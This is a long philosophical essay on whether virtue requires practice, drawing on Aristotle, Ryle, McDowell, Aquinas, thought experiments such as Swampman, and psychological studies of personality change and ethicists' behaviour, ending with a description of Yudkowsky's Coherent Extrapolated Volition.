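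On this account a second nature is firm but not completely fixed, since a person can lose a habit with enough effort. It can also be bad, since Aristotle is talking here about people who lack self-control. Cicero therefore adds a condition when he defines virtue as "a habit like a second nature, in accord with reason", a definition Aquinas quotes in *Of The Difference Between Moral And Intellectual Virtues*.

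### Why second nature is not routine

A woman has managed a hospital ward for twenty years. Every autumn she decides fairly which nurses will work on Christmas Day, and she isn't tempted to favour her friends. The manager of the next ward takes last year's list and moves every name down one place. Both find the job easy, and in many years both lists are fair.

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) drew a distinction that separates these two managers. He says that people build habits by drill, which is repetition, but build intelligent capacities by training, which uses criticism and example to stimulate the pupil's own judgement. People acting from mere habit repeat their earlier performances, while those engaged in an intelligent practice modify what they do in the light of what happened last time. Ryle contrasts someone walking along a pavement with a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the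 dark, who tests each step and is ready for emergencies.

Suppose a quiet nurse has worked three Christmases in a row because she twice swapped shifts to help a colleague. A manager who copies the old list gives her a fourth. A manager whose fairness is second nature but not a routine notices the three Christmases, gives the nurse the day off, and from then on asks about swaps before making the list.

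Aristotle's settled states are much closer to Ryle's intelligent capacities than to what Ryle calls habits. A courageous person may need to stand firm one day and retreat the next, so nobody could be courageous just by repeating the same response. This fits Hampson's point in *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* that habituation can involve reason. Practice that includes correction and example can produce judgement as well as regular behaviour.

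Ryle's contrast would be too sharp if it meant that intelligent people never act automatically. When a friend offers the manager theatre tickets in return for a better shift, she probably refuses without thinking about it. But unlike the manager who copies the list, she is ready to think about it if something is unusual, for instance if the friend bought the tickets months ago as a birthday present.

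### McDowell and Annas

John McDowell gave an influential account of what people like the manager are ready for. According to *Acquiring Aristotelian Virtue*, he understands a virtue as a sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person notices when a situation calls for kindness, and noticing this is enough to move them and to explain what they do. In later work he describes second nature in similar terms, as a responsiveness to reasons, which people acquire through their upbringing.

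McDowell thinks that for a virtuous person, the reasons for acting well silence all competing considerations. The virtuous manager may like the theatre, but she doesn't see the tickets as a reason to change the list. A continent manager would see them as a reason but not act on it. This account explains the difference between virtue and continence well, but it makes virtue hard to learn, because a learner is still tempted by reasons she is supposed to ignore.

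McDowell also thinks that people can't understand the virtuous outlook unless they share it. Rosalind Hursthouse similarly claims that virtuous people can't put what they know into rules or definitions, and that nobody else can share it without going through the same experiences. If this is right, a person's history matters a great deal, but perhaps only because people have no other way to get the knowledge. Hursthouse's point about rules doesn't show that someone who somehow got it another way wouldn't really have it.

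Julia Annas expects virtuous people to be able to say more about their reasons. She compares virtue to a practical skill, which a learner acquires by understanding what to follow in a role model, directing their own practice and striving to improve. The role model has to be able to give reasons. If the manager tells her deputy that swaps had hidden how often the quiet nurse worked, the deputy can use that explanation at Easter, even though the list looks completely different. Annas and Hursthouse disagree less than they seem to, because the manager can explain this decision without being able to write a rulebook for all of them.

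The comparison with skill also helps explain how something can be second nature without being routine. A pianist accompanying a singer doesn't deliberate about where to put each finger, but she still slows down when the singer does.

A serious objection is that people can have a skill without using it. *Acquiring Aristotelian Virtue*, drawing on work by Joseph Dunne, gives the example of a retired builder, who still knows how to build. A working builder can also decide not to build a particular house. But if the manager decided not to bother with fairness this Christmas, she would not be a just person. People can also use a skill for opposite purposes, as when a doctor uses medical knowledge to extract information under torture. Being just, unlike having a skill, includes a commitment to acting justly.

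Annas could answer that virtue is a skill combined with a commitment to good ends. This seems right, but it means that learning a skill is only part of learning a virtue. If the deputy were trained to spot unfair lists, she could use that training to write unfair lists that nobody would spot.

### Whether practice is a cause of virtue or part of it

Skills don't seem to require any particular history. If someone woke up able to play the piano, her friends would be astonished, but they would not deny that she could play.

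Some conditions do require a particular history. Skin is sunburnt only if the sun burnt it, so identical damage from a lamp would not be sunburn. Practice could be part of what virtue is in the same way, or it could be only the usual cause of virtue, as exercise is of strength. Someone born with an athlete's muscles would be as strong as the athlete without the exercise.

Aristotle's definition of virtue mentions decision, the mean and reason but not the person's past, and his three conditions for acting virtuously don't mention it either. He does say that nobody will become good without doing good acts, but this could be a claim about how people acquire virtue rather than about what virtue is. He compares virtue to bodily strength, which people acquire through exercise but which isn't defined by it. In Book I, chapter 9, he asks whether people achieve happiness by learning, by training or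 as a gift from the gods, and he leaves the last possibility to another inquiry. Since he thinks happiness consists in virtuous activity, he could have ruled out a gift from the gods immediately if virtue required practice by definition.

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian who took over much of Aristotle's ethics, gives an example that also suggests practice is a cause of virtue. In his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent's *Question 65. The connection of virtues*), he says that someone who has learned to be generous with small sums and then comes into a fortune will need very little practice to acquire magnificence, the virtue of spending large sums well. How much practice people need depends on how far they are from the virtue, as one would expect if practice produces it.

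Someone who thinks virtue needs a history could say that virtue is an achievement, like winning a race, and that nobody can have it without having done something to achieve it. People admire a manager who overcame years of favouritism more than one who was always fair. But they can admire her for *becoming* fair without thinking that this makes her fairer now. One way to test whether anything else about the past matters is to imagine people who have the same dispositions as a just person but did not get them by practice.

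### A duplicate made a moment ago

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, walks out of the swamp and greets Davidson's friends in English, and nobody notices any difference.

Suppose the same thing happens to the ward manager one evening in October. The next day her duplicate goes to work and writes the Christmas list. It gives the quiet nurse the day off and turns down the theatre tickets, although it has never practised anything. The argument that the duplicate is just goes as follows:

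1. Whether someone is just depends on how they tend to see, feel, choose and act.
2. The duplicate has the same tendencies as the manager, who is just.
3. So the duplicate is just.

Aristotle's requirement that virtue be a firm state does not rule out a person's being virtuous after one day. Firmness is about how a person would hold up under pressure, and a state can be firm before it is tested, just as a new bridge can be strong before any lorry has crossed it.

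Davidson would reject step 2. He argued that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it never learned them through contact with the things they are about. This is a strong version of semantic externalism, the view that what people mean depends partly on factors outside them. Hilary Putnam had defended externalism by imagining a distant planet where the liquid that people call "water" is chemically different from ours. People there could be in the same brain state as people here and still mean something different by the word. If Davidson is right, the duplicate has no beliefs about the nurses, so it can't act with knowledge or choose an act for its own sake, and it therefore lacks the virtue of justice.

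This would show that the duplicate lacks virtue because it has no history of contact with people and things, not because it lacks practice. Davidson requires that history even for the belief that it is raining, and the most unjust manager in the hospital has it too. So even on his view, it doesn't follow that a just person must have a past full of just acts.

The duplicate also seems to deserve no thanks from the nurses for the manager's twenty years of fairness. It might seem to remember promising someone Easter off, though it has never promised anything. These facts affect what others owe it and perhaps what it owes them. But a just person who started on the ward yesterday has no past there either. And if the duplicate can think, it seems to deserve as much credit for this year's list as the manager would have, because the list expresses its own view of what is fair.

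### A pill that makes people just

Philosophers who debate moral enhancement ask whether drugs or other technology could make people morally better, and whether anyone should use them. No existing drug could turn someone into a just person overnight, but suppose a pill could. Someone who took it would have an ordinary past, so Davidson's doubts about thought wouldn't arise. For years, the manager's deputy has given her friends the best shifts. One night she takes the pill, and by morning she sees, feels, chooses and acts as the manager does.

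The argument that the deputy is now a just person is the same as the one for the duplicate, but it is stronger here because she knows the nurses and nobody doubts that she has beliefs.

She might lack understanding. Hursthouse points out that people often have to work out what a situation is really about. For example, it may matter that a nurse exaggerates slights because she has low self-esteem, and the deputy could realise this only by knowing her well and reading her body language. *Acquiring Aristotelian Virtue* compares moral development to the way eyesight develops, as a person gradually learns to focus and to use both eyes together, rather than to the moment of opening one's eyes. A pill that only made the deputy *want* to be fair would give her something like natural virtue, and she might still announce in front of everyone that the nurse is getting Christmas off out of pity.

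But this objection applies to a weaker pill than the imagined one, which also changes what the deputy notices. The pill wouldn't have to give her false memories of learning to notice it, because people often keep an ability after forgetting how they got it. The manager has probably forgotten most of the lists she learned fairness from.

A harder question is whether the deputy *knows* her new judgements are right. On the first morning she has no evidence that her new sense of fairness is any better than her old one. She is right only because the people who made the pill were right, much as the child in the shop was right because her father was. She does seem to lack something here. She could make up for it by comparing her lists with the manager's and listening to the nurses' complaints, which might take months but not twenty years.

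The deputy might also deserve less credit because she didn't form her own character. *Acquiring Aristotelian Virtue* also discusses the philosopher David Bakhurst, who says that learners join an existing tradition of giving reasons but have to choose their attitudes for themselves, so that others can hold them accountable. The deputy has some claim to have chosen her new attitudes if she took the pill because she was ashamed of her favouritism, but none if a colleague slipped it into her tea. Yet she would write the same list for the same reasons either way. Children don't choose their upbringing, so if an unchosen start ruled out virtue, many well-raised people couldn't be virtuous either.

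Some critics of moral enhancement object that it would take away people's freedom to do wrong. This would be a good objection to a pill that stopped the deputy's hand whenever she began to write an unfair list. She would then do just acts without acting justly. But the pill in the example changes what she sees as a reason and leaves her to decide. The manager probably couldn't bring herself to sell a shift for theatre tickets, and nobody thinks this makes her less free.

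### Virtues given by God

Aquinas believed that people receive some virtues without practice. In New Advent's *Question 63. The cause of virtues*, he compares three views of where virtues come from. The Platonists thought that people already have them and that practice only removes what hinders them, as polishing brightens iron. The Persian philosopher Avicenna thought that they come entirely from outside. Aquinas prefers Aristotle's view that nature gives people an aptitude for virtue but not complete virtue.

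Aquinas adds a kind of virtue that Aristotle doesn't have. He holds that repeated acts can produce virtues that meet the standard of human reason, but that the virtues that direct people to eternal life with God are "infused", meaning that God gives them directly. Miner (2018), in *Infused virtue as virtue simply*, discusses the definition of virtue that Aquinas took from Augustine, which ends "which God works in us without us".

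This definition makes a virtue's origin part of what the virtue is. Aquinas cites the definition to support his claim that infused and acquired virtues differ in kind, but his main reason is that they follow different standards. Acquired temperance requires eating in a way that doesn't harm one's health or cloud one's reason, while infused temperance can require fasting.

Aquinas also considers the objection that a difference in origin is not a difference in kind. In the Bible, God gives sight to a man born blind, and the objector points out that the man's new eye is the same kind as anyone else's. Aquinas agrees about the eye, because it does what other eyes do. He adds that the same would be true if God miraculously gave someone the virtues that people normally acquire by acts. So although he thinks infused virtues are a different kind, he accepts that the ordinary kind could exist without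 practice. A reader who doesn't believe in miracles can still accept this reasoning about what makes two virtues the same.

A person with infused virtue may not find it easy to act virtuously. *Infused Virtue and the Effects of Acquired Vice* (Sherwin 2009) discusses Matt Talbot, a Dublin labourer who drank heavily from about age fifteen until twenty-eight. One Saturday in 1884 he had no wages because he had spent the week drinking, so he waited outside a pub for his coworkers, but none of them would buy him a drink. He gave up alcohol that day and never drank again, but at first he craved it so badly that he stopped carrying money.

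Aristotle would probably call Talbot continent, since he refused drinks he badly wanted. But Aquinas held that someone can have an infused virtue and still find it difficult to use, because dispositions from earlier acts get in the way, and Sherwin applies this to Talbot. Similarly, a scholar who is sleepy or ill has trouble thinking about things he knows well. On this view Talbot's craving was no longer a vice, because it no longer governed what he did. Sherwin concedes that infused virtues are "a very strange type of virtue".

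The comparison with the scholar is only partly convincing. His sleepiness has nothing to do with how much he knows, whereas Aristotle treats what people enjoy as a test of their character. Aquinas himself says that acquired virtue makes people feel the struggle less, because repeatedly resisting a passion breaks their habit of giving in to it. Infused virtue only ensures that they don't give in.

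Some theologians rejected infused moral virtues. The medieval philosopher Duns Scotus held that God gives people faith, hope and charity, and that these help Christians gradually acquire courage, temperance and the other moral virtues through practice. Odon Lottin defended a similar position in the twentieth century. Sherwin replies that Talbot had no acquired temperance for charity to work with, yet he stopped drinking at once. But Scotus could say that love of God led Talbot to refuse each drink, and that the refusals slowly made him temperate. This explanation fits the facts about as well as Sherwin's, and Sherwin accepts that nobody can prove anything about grace from psychological experience.

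Even if Talbot did receive a virtue that Saturday, his difficulty doesn't show that virtue requires practice. He struggled because he had spent thirteen years practising the opposite. Aquinas says that acquired virtue avoids this difficulty because the repeated acts that produce it also remove the contrary dispositions (New Advent translation). If the gift had also removed Talbot's craving, he would have had nothing to struggle against. The manager's duplicate has no old craving like Talbot's, and the deputy's pill would have to take away the pleasure she gets from rewarding her friends.

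### Other routes to the same state

Practice therefore seems to be the usual cause of virtue, not part of what virtue is. The duplicate and the deputy lack credit for becoming just, but people can be just without deserving that credit. Ease and understanding, however, are part of the state itself, so a route that left them out would lead to a different state. A miracle, a pill or a simulated life that supplied them could in principle make someone just without practice.

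Someone who became just without practice might still need practice to stay just. If adults must keep confirming their habits, as Sanderse emphasises, there is no reason to exempt such a person. If the duplicate started accepting theatre tickets, it would gradually become unjust, as the manager would have.

Finding another route is also much harder than saying that one is possible. The makers of the pill would have to know what a fair manager notices, ignores and enjoys. They couldn't get all of this from a rulebook if Hursthouse is right that virtuous people can't put what they know into rules. They would probably have to study people like the manager, who learned to be fair by writing Christmas lists for twenty years.

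## What studies show about practice, intention and reflection

If practice is the usual cause of virtue, psychologists can help determine how much it contributes. Nobody has followed learners for years and measured whether they became just people, but researchers have compared doing something with wanting to do it, thinking about it and imagining it.

Suppose a man decides that he should be a more attentive son. He could resolve to ring his mother more often, read philosophy about what grown children owe their parents, rehearse a phone call in his head, or actually ring her.

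### Wanting to change and acting on it

Psychologists often describe people by five broad traits, or typical patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Most people say they would like to change their traits. In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018) tested whether wanting to change them is enough.

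Researchers followed 377 psychology students at two American universities through a 15-week semester. The students chose which traits to work on and each week accepted between one and four "challenges" from a list. A challenge for extraversion might be to introduce themselves to someone new, and one for agreeableness might be to give a friend or relative a genuine compliment. A week later they reported how often they had done each one. They also filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire every week.

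Students who completed more challenges grew more in three of the five traits. The figures below give the extra monthly growth in each trait, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), for students who completed one standard deviation more challenges than average.

| Trait | Students who chose it | Extra growth per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 200 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
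| Agreeableness | 70 | 0.03 | −0.00 to 0.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 179 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Emotional stability | 225 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Openness | 110 | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 |

These effects are small. A student who completed two extraversion challenges a week could expect to gain 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the whole semester, while one who completed none could expect to become slightly less extraverted. Harder challenges worked no better overall than easy ones. The estimate for agreeableness, the trait closest to a moral one, is nearly as large as the others, but it is uncertain because few students chose to work on that trait.

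Choosing a trait did not predict growth in it once Hudson and colleagues accounted for completed challenges. Among students who completed the same number of challenges, those who had accepted more grew less in every trait except openness. Hudson and colleagues suggest that failing to complete challenges may have discouraged these students, or that accepting a challenge may have felt like progress and made them less inclined to act.

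The result may also have another explanation, because the count of completed challenges includes repetitions. One student could have accepted many challenges and done each once, without failing any, while another accepted a few and did them every day. The numbers accepted and completed were also closely correlated (0.90 for extraversion), which makes it hard to estimate their effects separately. So the study gives stronger support to the claim that accepting challenges is not enough than to the claim that accepting them does harm.

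The study also doesn't prove that completing challenges changed anyone, because Hudson and colleagues didn't assign students to complete more or fewer of them. A student who happens to be making friends that term will find it easier to introduce herself to strangers and will also rate herself as more outgoing. The study website also awarded medals for repeated success, which may have led some students to conclude that they had changed.

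### Experiments on changing personality

Randomised experiments avoid the first of these problems. *Volitional personality trait change* describes two 16-week experiments in which some students set weekly goals that fitted the traits they wanted, and others did not. In one experiment, setting goals made no difference. In the other, the students who set goals learned to write more specific plans for carrying them out, and they changed more than the control group in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. A plan to invite two friends to lunch on Tuesday, for instance, is easier to carry out than a plan to be more social.

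People in both experiments who wanted more of a trait tended to gain it. They may have been working on it by themselves, so this doesn't establish that wanting is enough. Hudson and colleagues also mention a study by Robinson and others that found no link between people's goals and how they had changed a year later.

In the largest of these trials, *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested a smartphone app on 1,523 adults. For three months, a chatbot coached people towards a change they had chosen, giving them information, tasks and feedback twice a day. By their own ratings, people who wanted more of a trait gained about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52), and people who wanted less of one changed by a similar amount. Their friends, relatives and partners noticed the increases too (d = 0.35),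 though they didn't reliably notice the decreases. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

The friends' ratings make this better evidence than self-report alone. But the control group waited only one month before getting the app, so nobody knows how untreated people would have changed over the full three months. Many participants also lost interest. Only 874 of the 1,523 answered even one weekly questionnaire, according to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024). A follow-up after a year found that the changes had lasted or grown, but the people who stayed that long were more conscientious and agreeable than those who dropped out.

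When a coach gives information, sets tasks and encourages reflection, we also can't tell which of these caused any change. Allemand and colleagues tried to find out from the weekly answers of 679 participants. In weeks when people reported more practice than usual, they also reported behaving more like the person they wanted to be (r = 0.27). Insight into themselves was more weakly linked to this behaviour (r = 0.15). This slightly favours practice, but people who reported more of one nearly always reported more of the other. Allemand and colleagues concluded that the questions measured a single thing. An experiment that gave some people only tasks and others only reflection would be a much better test.

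Therapy seems to change traits as well. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) covers 207 studies, most of them clinical, with an average effect of d = 0.37 over about 24 weeks. But Hudson and colleagues point out that depression can lower someone's score for extraversion, so a patient who recovers may only be returning to how they were before they fell ill.

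### Whether people change or only describe themselves differently

Most of these studies measure traits by asking people to describe themselves. After three months with a coaching app, the man who wants to be a better son may call himself more attentive because he expects to have improved.

In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults* (2025), Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues gave 165 people aged 19 to 78 an eight-week course in handling stress and getting on with others. The participants filled in questionnaires and took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to estimate how readily people connect themselves with words such as "calm". Their questionnaire scores rose for both emotional stability and extraversion, but on the implicit test only extraversion changed.

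The weekly reports also cast doubt on the idea that repeated behaviour builds up into a trait. People who became calmer from week to week later described themselves as more stable in general, but the implicit test didn't show this change. People who behaved in a more outgoing way from week to week showed no corresponding change in extraversion on either measure. The study is small and reaction times are a rough guide to character, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results, but it also doesn't confirm them where confirmation would have been most useful.

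Reflection alone can also change questionnaire scores. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social Emotional Trait Development* (Küchler, 2025), comparing themselves with various standards changed how people described their traits but not their implicit associations. If self-reflection is enough to change the answers, a coaching programme that includes a lot of it will seem to work whether or not anyone behaves differently.

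Researchers sometimes judge personality change interventions by whether people end up closer to the personality they would like to have. In *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025) contrast two ways this can happen, self-improvement and self-acceptance. A man who wants to be a better son could ring his mother more, or he could decide that he is already good enough. Either would narrow the gap between the personality he has and the one he wants, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that anyone has become better.

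Overall, the trials give some reason to think that acting on a wish to change produces more change than the wish alone. *Leveraging Personality Dynamics for Volitional Personality Change Interventions* describes the effects as generally small and varying a lot between studies.

### How ethics professors behave

If reflection made people good, ethics professors should be morally better than other professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, giving to charity, belonging to academic societies and answering surveys honestly. They also measured what the professors did in some of these areas.

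The ethicists had somewhat stricter moral views, but Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, reports that they did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any of the eight measures. They also weren't reliably better at living up to their own opinions. Their behavior matched their stated views more closely than the other groups' did on voting, but less closely on charity.

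The researchers emailed the professors and counted the replies. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of the emails and professors outside philosophy answered 58 per cent, which is not a significant difference, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of students' emails answered about 64 per cent of the researchers' emails. That people's reports can differ this much from their conduct is also a reason to be careful with the personality studies, because the students in them reported their own completed challenges.

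Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. According to Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, they again found that the ethicists held stricter views but showed no general difference in behaviour or consistency, except that German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

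These surveys can't show what reflection does to any particular person. Perhaps people who struggle to behave well are more likely to take up ethics, and years of study have raised their behavior to the average. Much work in ethics is also very abstract. A professor can spend a decade on the meaning of the word "ought" without thinking about how she treats her mother. Her work may never have given her any practical advice, unlike Aristotle's patients, who listen to the doctor and then ignore the advice. Schwitzgebel and Rust thought it too early to conclude that philosophical ethics has no practical benefit.

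Still, the surveys are evidence against the idea that reflection is enough, because ethicists reflect more than almost anyone and can control most of the eight matters.

### An ethics class that changed what students ate

An experiment can show what reflection does, because the people who reflect are similar at the start to those who don't. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article on the ethics of eating meat, could watch a short video about it, and discussed it for 50 minutes. The rest did the same with charitable giving. The researchers then checked anonymised records of the students' campus meal card purchases. The students didn't know their purchases were being studied, so they had no reason to change them to make a good impression.

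Among students who had studied meat, the share of their spending that went to meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, according to early results reported in Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*. The researchers saw no sign of a return to old habits in their two months of data.

The meat result was a surprise because Schwitzgebel's earlier review, also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, had suggested that ethics teaching has no overall effect on conduct. He had found only four usable studies, two laboratory studies of honesty and two of gifts to student charities, and thought these were too few to settle the matter. The meat result has held up better than one might have expected. Jalil and others found a similar fall in 2020. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, then extended the research to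 730 more students, half of whom also saw footage from factory farms.

So reflection can change what people do, at least for a while and in one part of their lives. The German-speaking ethicists also differed from their colleagues about meat, so this subject may be unusually open to argument. Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel chose it partly because students' opinions about it are unstable. A student who has never thought about where a burger comes from can learn something new in an hour, which is harder with a duty everybody already knows, such as calling their mother.

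Ordering a different lunch is also easy and takes no practice, while answering every student's email takes patience and attention day after day. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because giving money to charity is easy too, and that was where the ethicists' conduct matched their opinions worst. Perhaps cost matters as well, since the bean burrito is no more expensive.

### Practice in imagination

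The man could also prepare for the phone call by imagining it. Sports psychologists have studied this kind of rehearsal, which they call mental practice, for decades. A golfer, for example, sits still and imagines the putt. According to *Best practice for motor imagery*, Feltz and Landers combined 60 studies in 1983 and found that mental practice was better than no practice but worse than physical practice.

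Other reviews report the same order and estimate the size of the effects. *The Representation of Motor (Inter)action, States of Action, and Learning* cites a meta-analysis with an average effect of d = 0.53 for mental practice and 0.78 for physical practice, so imagining was about two-thirds as effective as doing. *Sport psychology and performance meta-analyses* lists another, of 37 studies, that found a correlation of 0.24 between mental practice and performance, equivalent to a d of about 0.5. *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance* gives a higher estimate of 0.75 for athletes who used imagery, but it comes from only five studies and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.36.

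For muscle strength, *Elderly may benefit more from motor imagery training in gaining muscle strength* compares imagery training with physical training in 15 studies and gives physical training an advantage of 0.38. Adding imagery to physical training made almost no difference (0.04). Reviewers disagree about how useful the combination is in general. Some studies have found it at least as good as physical practice, but in *Perceptual-Cognitive Changes During Motor Learning*, people who practised putting and also imagined it putted no better than people who only practised.

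These results are more favourable to imagination than one might expect, since even muscles can get stronger without moving. But they are about movements, and it is unclear how far they apply to conduct. Someone learning to putt already knows what counts as success and wants it. The man's difficulty may be that he gets bored on the phone, and he could imagine many pleasant conversations without becoming more patient during a dull one.

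### Traits, habits and virtue

Suppose that after a year the man rings his mother every Sunday at six. He may have formed a habit, meaning something he does on cue and with little thought. If he now also remembers friends' birthdays and arrives on time, these habits may be part of a change in a trait such as conscientiousness. Neither change would show that he has a virtue, because he might ring his mother while watching football with the sound down and barely listen to her.

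A person can score high on the five personality traits and still have serious faults. An embezzler can be conscientious, and an agreeable person may keep quiet about a colleague's theft. An introvert can be perfectly just. So when a student becomes more extraverted by talking to strangers, this supports the general idea that people can change by acting differently, but it doesn't show that people become just by doing just acts.

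The trait studies don't show much about habits either. Hudson and colleagues suggest that behaviour becomes automatic if people keep it up for long enough, and then turns into a trait. They measured how often students behaved in certain ways and how the students rated themselves, but not whether the behaviour had become automatic.

Aristotle sets three conditions for acting virtuously, and no study measures them all. The person must act with knowledge, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm state. The surveys of ethicists measured moral opinions, which are part of the first condition. Follow-ups in the app trial show that some changes last, though lasting a year in ordinary life is less than Aristotle means by a firm state. The meal-card records are the best measure of conduct in any of these studies, but they can't show whether a student chose a meatless meal out of concern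 for animals or, say, because friends from the class were nearby.

*Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* describes a year-long study of American adults' New Year's resolutions. Most resolutions were a means to something else, but how well people kept them depended more on whether they found the pursuit worthwhile in itself. The same was true of adults in China. This fits Burnyeat's view that learners need to discover something enjoyable in what they are practising. If the man comes to like talking to his mother, he will probably still be ringing her at the end of the year. But the study doesn't show that practice produces this enjoyment, and a person can enjoy a pursuit for itself without seeing anything noble in it.

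### Whether circumstances matter more than character

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris questioned whether people have firm states of character. Citing psychological experiments, they argued that behavior depends much more on small features of people's circumstances than on broad traits such as honesty or compassion. If this situationist objection is right, practice might do little to form such states.

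In a famous experiment published in 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at a Princeton seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. Speaking on the parable made no significant difference to whether they helped, although with so few students the study could have missed a moderate effect.

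In one experiment, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, but only one of 25 people who hadn't found one did. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. Situationists also cite research from the 1920s by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal. A child's honesty in one setting only weakly predicted the same child's honesty in another.

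One reply is that Aristotle never thought virtue was common. He says that most people obey from fear of penalties, so he would expect most seminarians in a hurry to walk past. This defends his definition of virtue better than his account of habituation. The seminarians had presumably had more moral training than most people, and situationists can question how much it helped them if being late was enough to undo it.

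Another reply is that a single act is a poor measure of anyone's character. If the correlation between two single acts is r, and the acts are otherwise comparable, the correlation between the averages of two sets of n acts is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.2 and n = 25, this is about 0.86. So how often a man rings his mother this year may be a good guide to how often he will ring next year, even if one Sunday's behaviour barely predicts the next. The calculation shows that people can have stable dispositions even if their individual acts are hard to predict. But virtue is supposed to hold in difficult cases, and someone who acts well on average may still fail in those.

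How people understand their situation also matters. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued that a child who pockets some loose change may not think of it as stealing, so the researchers and the child may disagree about whether it was a test of honesty. A hurried seminarian may also have been thinking of the people waiting for him, and so been torn between two obligations rather than indifferent to the groaning. That is a reasonable excuse for hesitating, though a person of practical wisdom would surely have seen that the talk could wait.

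Doris accepts that people have narrow traits, such as being brave when sailing in rough weather with friends. If practice produces traits like these, it still changes people, but each trait applies in fewer situations than a word like "courage" or "honesty" suggests. For example, the girl who always returns extra change in shops might grow up to cheat on her taxes.

The objection therefore seems to cast more doubt on the breadth of what people acquire than on whether they acquire anything. It also gives learners a reason to practise in varied circumstances, including inconvenient ones. If the man has only rung his mother on quiet Sundays, he hasn't yet practised ringing her when he is running late.

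## Whether reflection alone can reach the ideal self

Practice is slow, and few people become everything they would like to be. A possible shortcut is to work out what someone would want if they were already better, and act on that now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do this for everyone alive. The AI would look for what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

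### Fred's diamond and Fred's hatred

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. His *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would not help him, even though he asked for it.

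This is a simple case of extrapolation, working out what a person would want if they changed in specified ways. Only one of Fred's beliefs has to change, and he would agree with the result as soon as he looked in the boxes. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate much further. In what he calls poetic terms, CEV is what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where enough of these wishes agreed, and strong, settled wishes would count for more than weak or confused ones.

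To explain the clause about the people we wished we were, Yudkowsky supposes that Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy that hates nobody. This hope would deepen over the years, even after he found out that no such beings exist. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill him. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder isn't part of Fred's volition.

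More facts about Steve might not have changed Fred's mind. A feeling has to change, because Fred himself wishes he didn't have it. So the standard for correcting what Fred wants now is his ideal self, the person he wishes to be.

Yudkowsky trusts extrapolations less the further they go, and he offers three rough measures of the problem. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone is equally likely to want either of two things tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before the result seemed obvious, and at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Box B is a short distance from Fred, and sparing Steve is a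 medium distance from him.

Working out what someone would want if they were the better person they wish to be can lead far from what they want now, and it can make the result either harder or easier to predict. A person who can't decide what kind of person to be leaves hundreds of later decisions open. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people do this badly and are too fond of interfering.

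### Whether CEV is only reflection

The 2004 proposal involves more than thinking. Yudkowsky says the AI should not extrapolate the person someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell, because people predictably affect one another, and some of these effects make them nicer. Asked how the extrapolation would work, he imagined giving a person new knowledge, having them think for a year, and watching what they would believe after growing up for fifty years. Because growing up involves acting as well as thinking, this version seems to include simulated practice, in which a modelled person acts and changes in response to the consequences.

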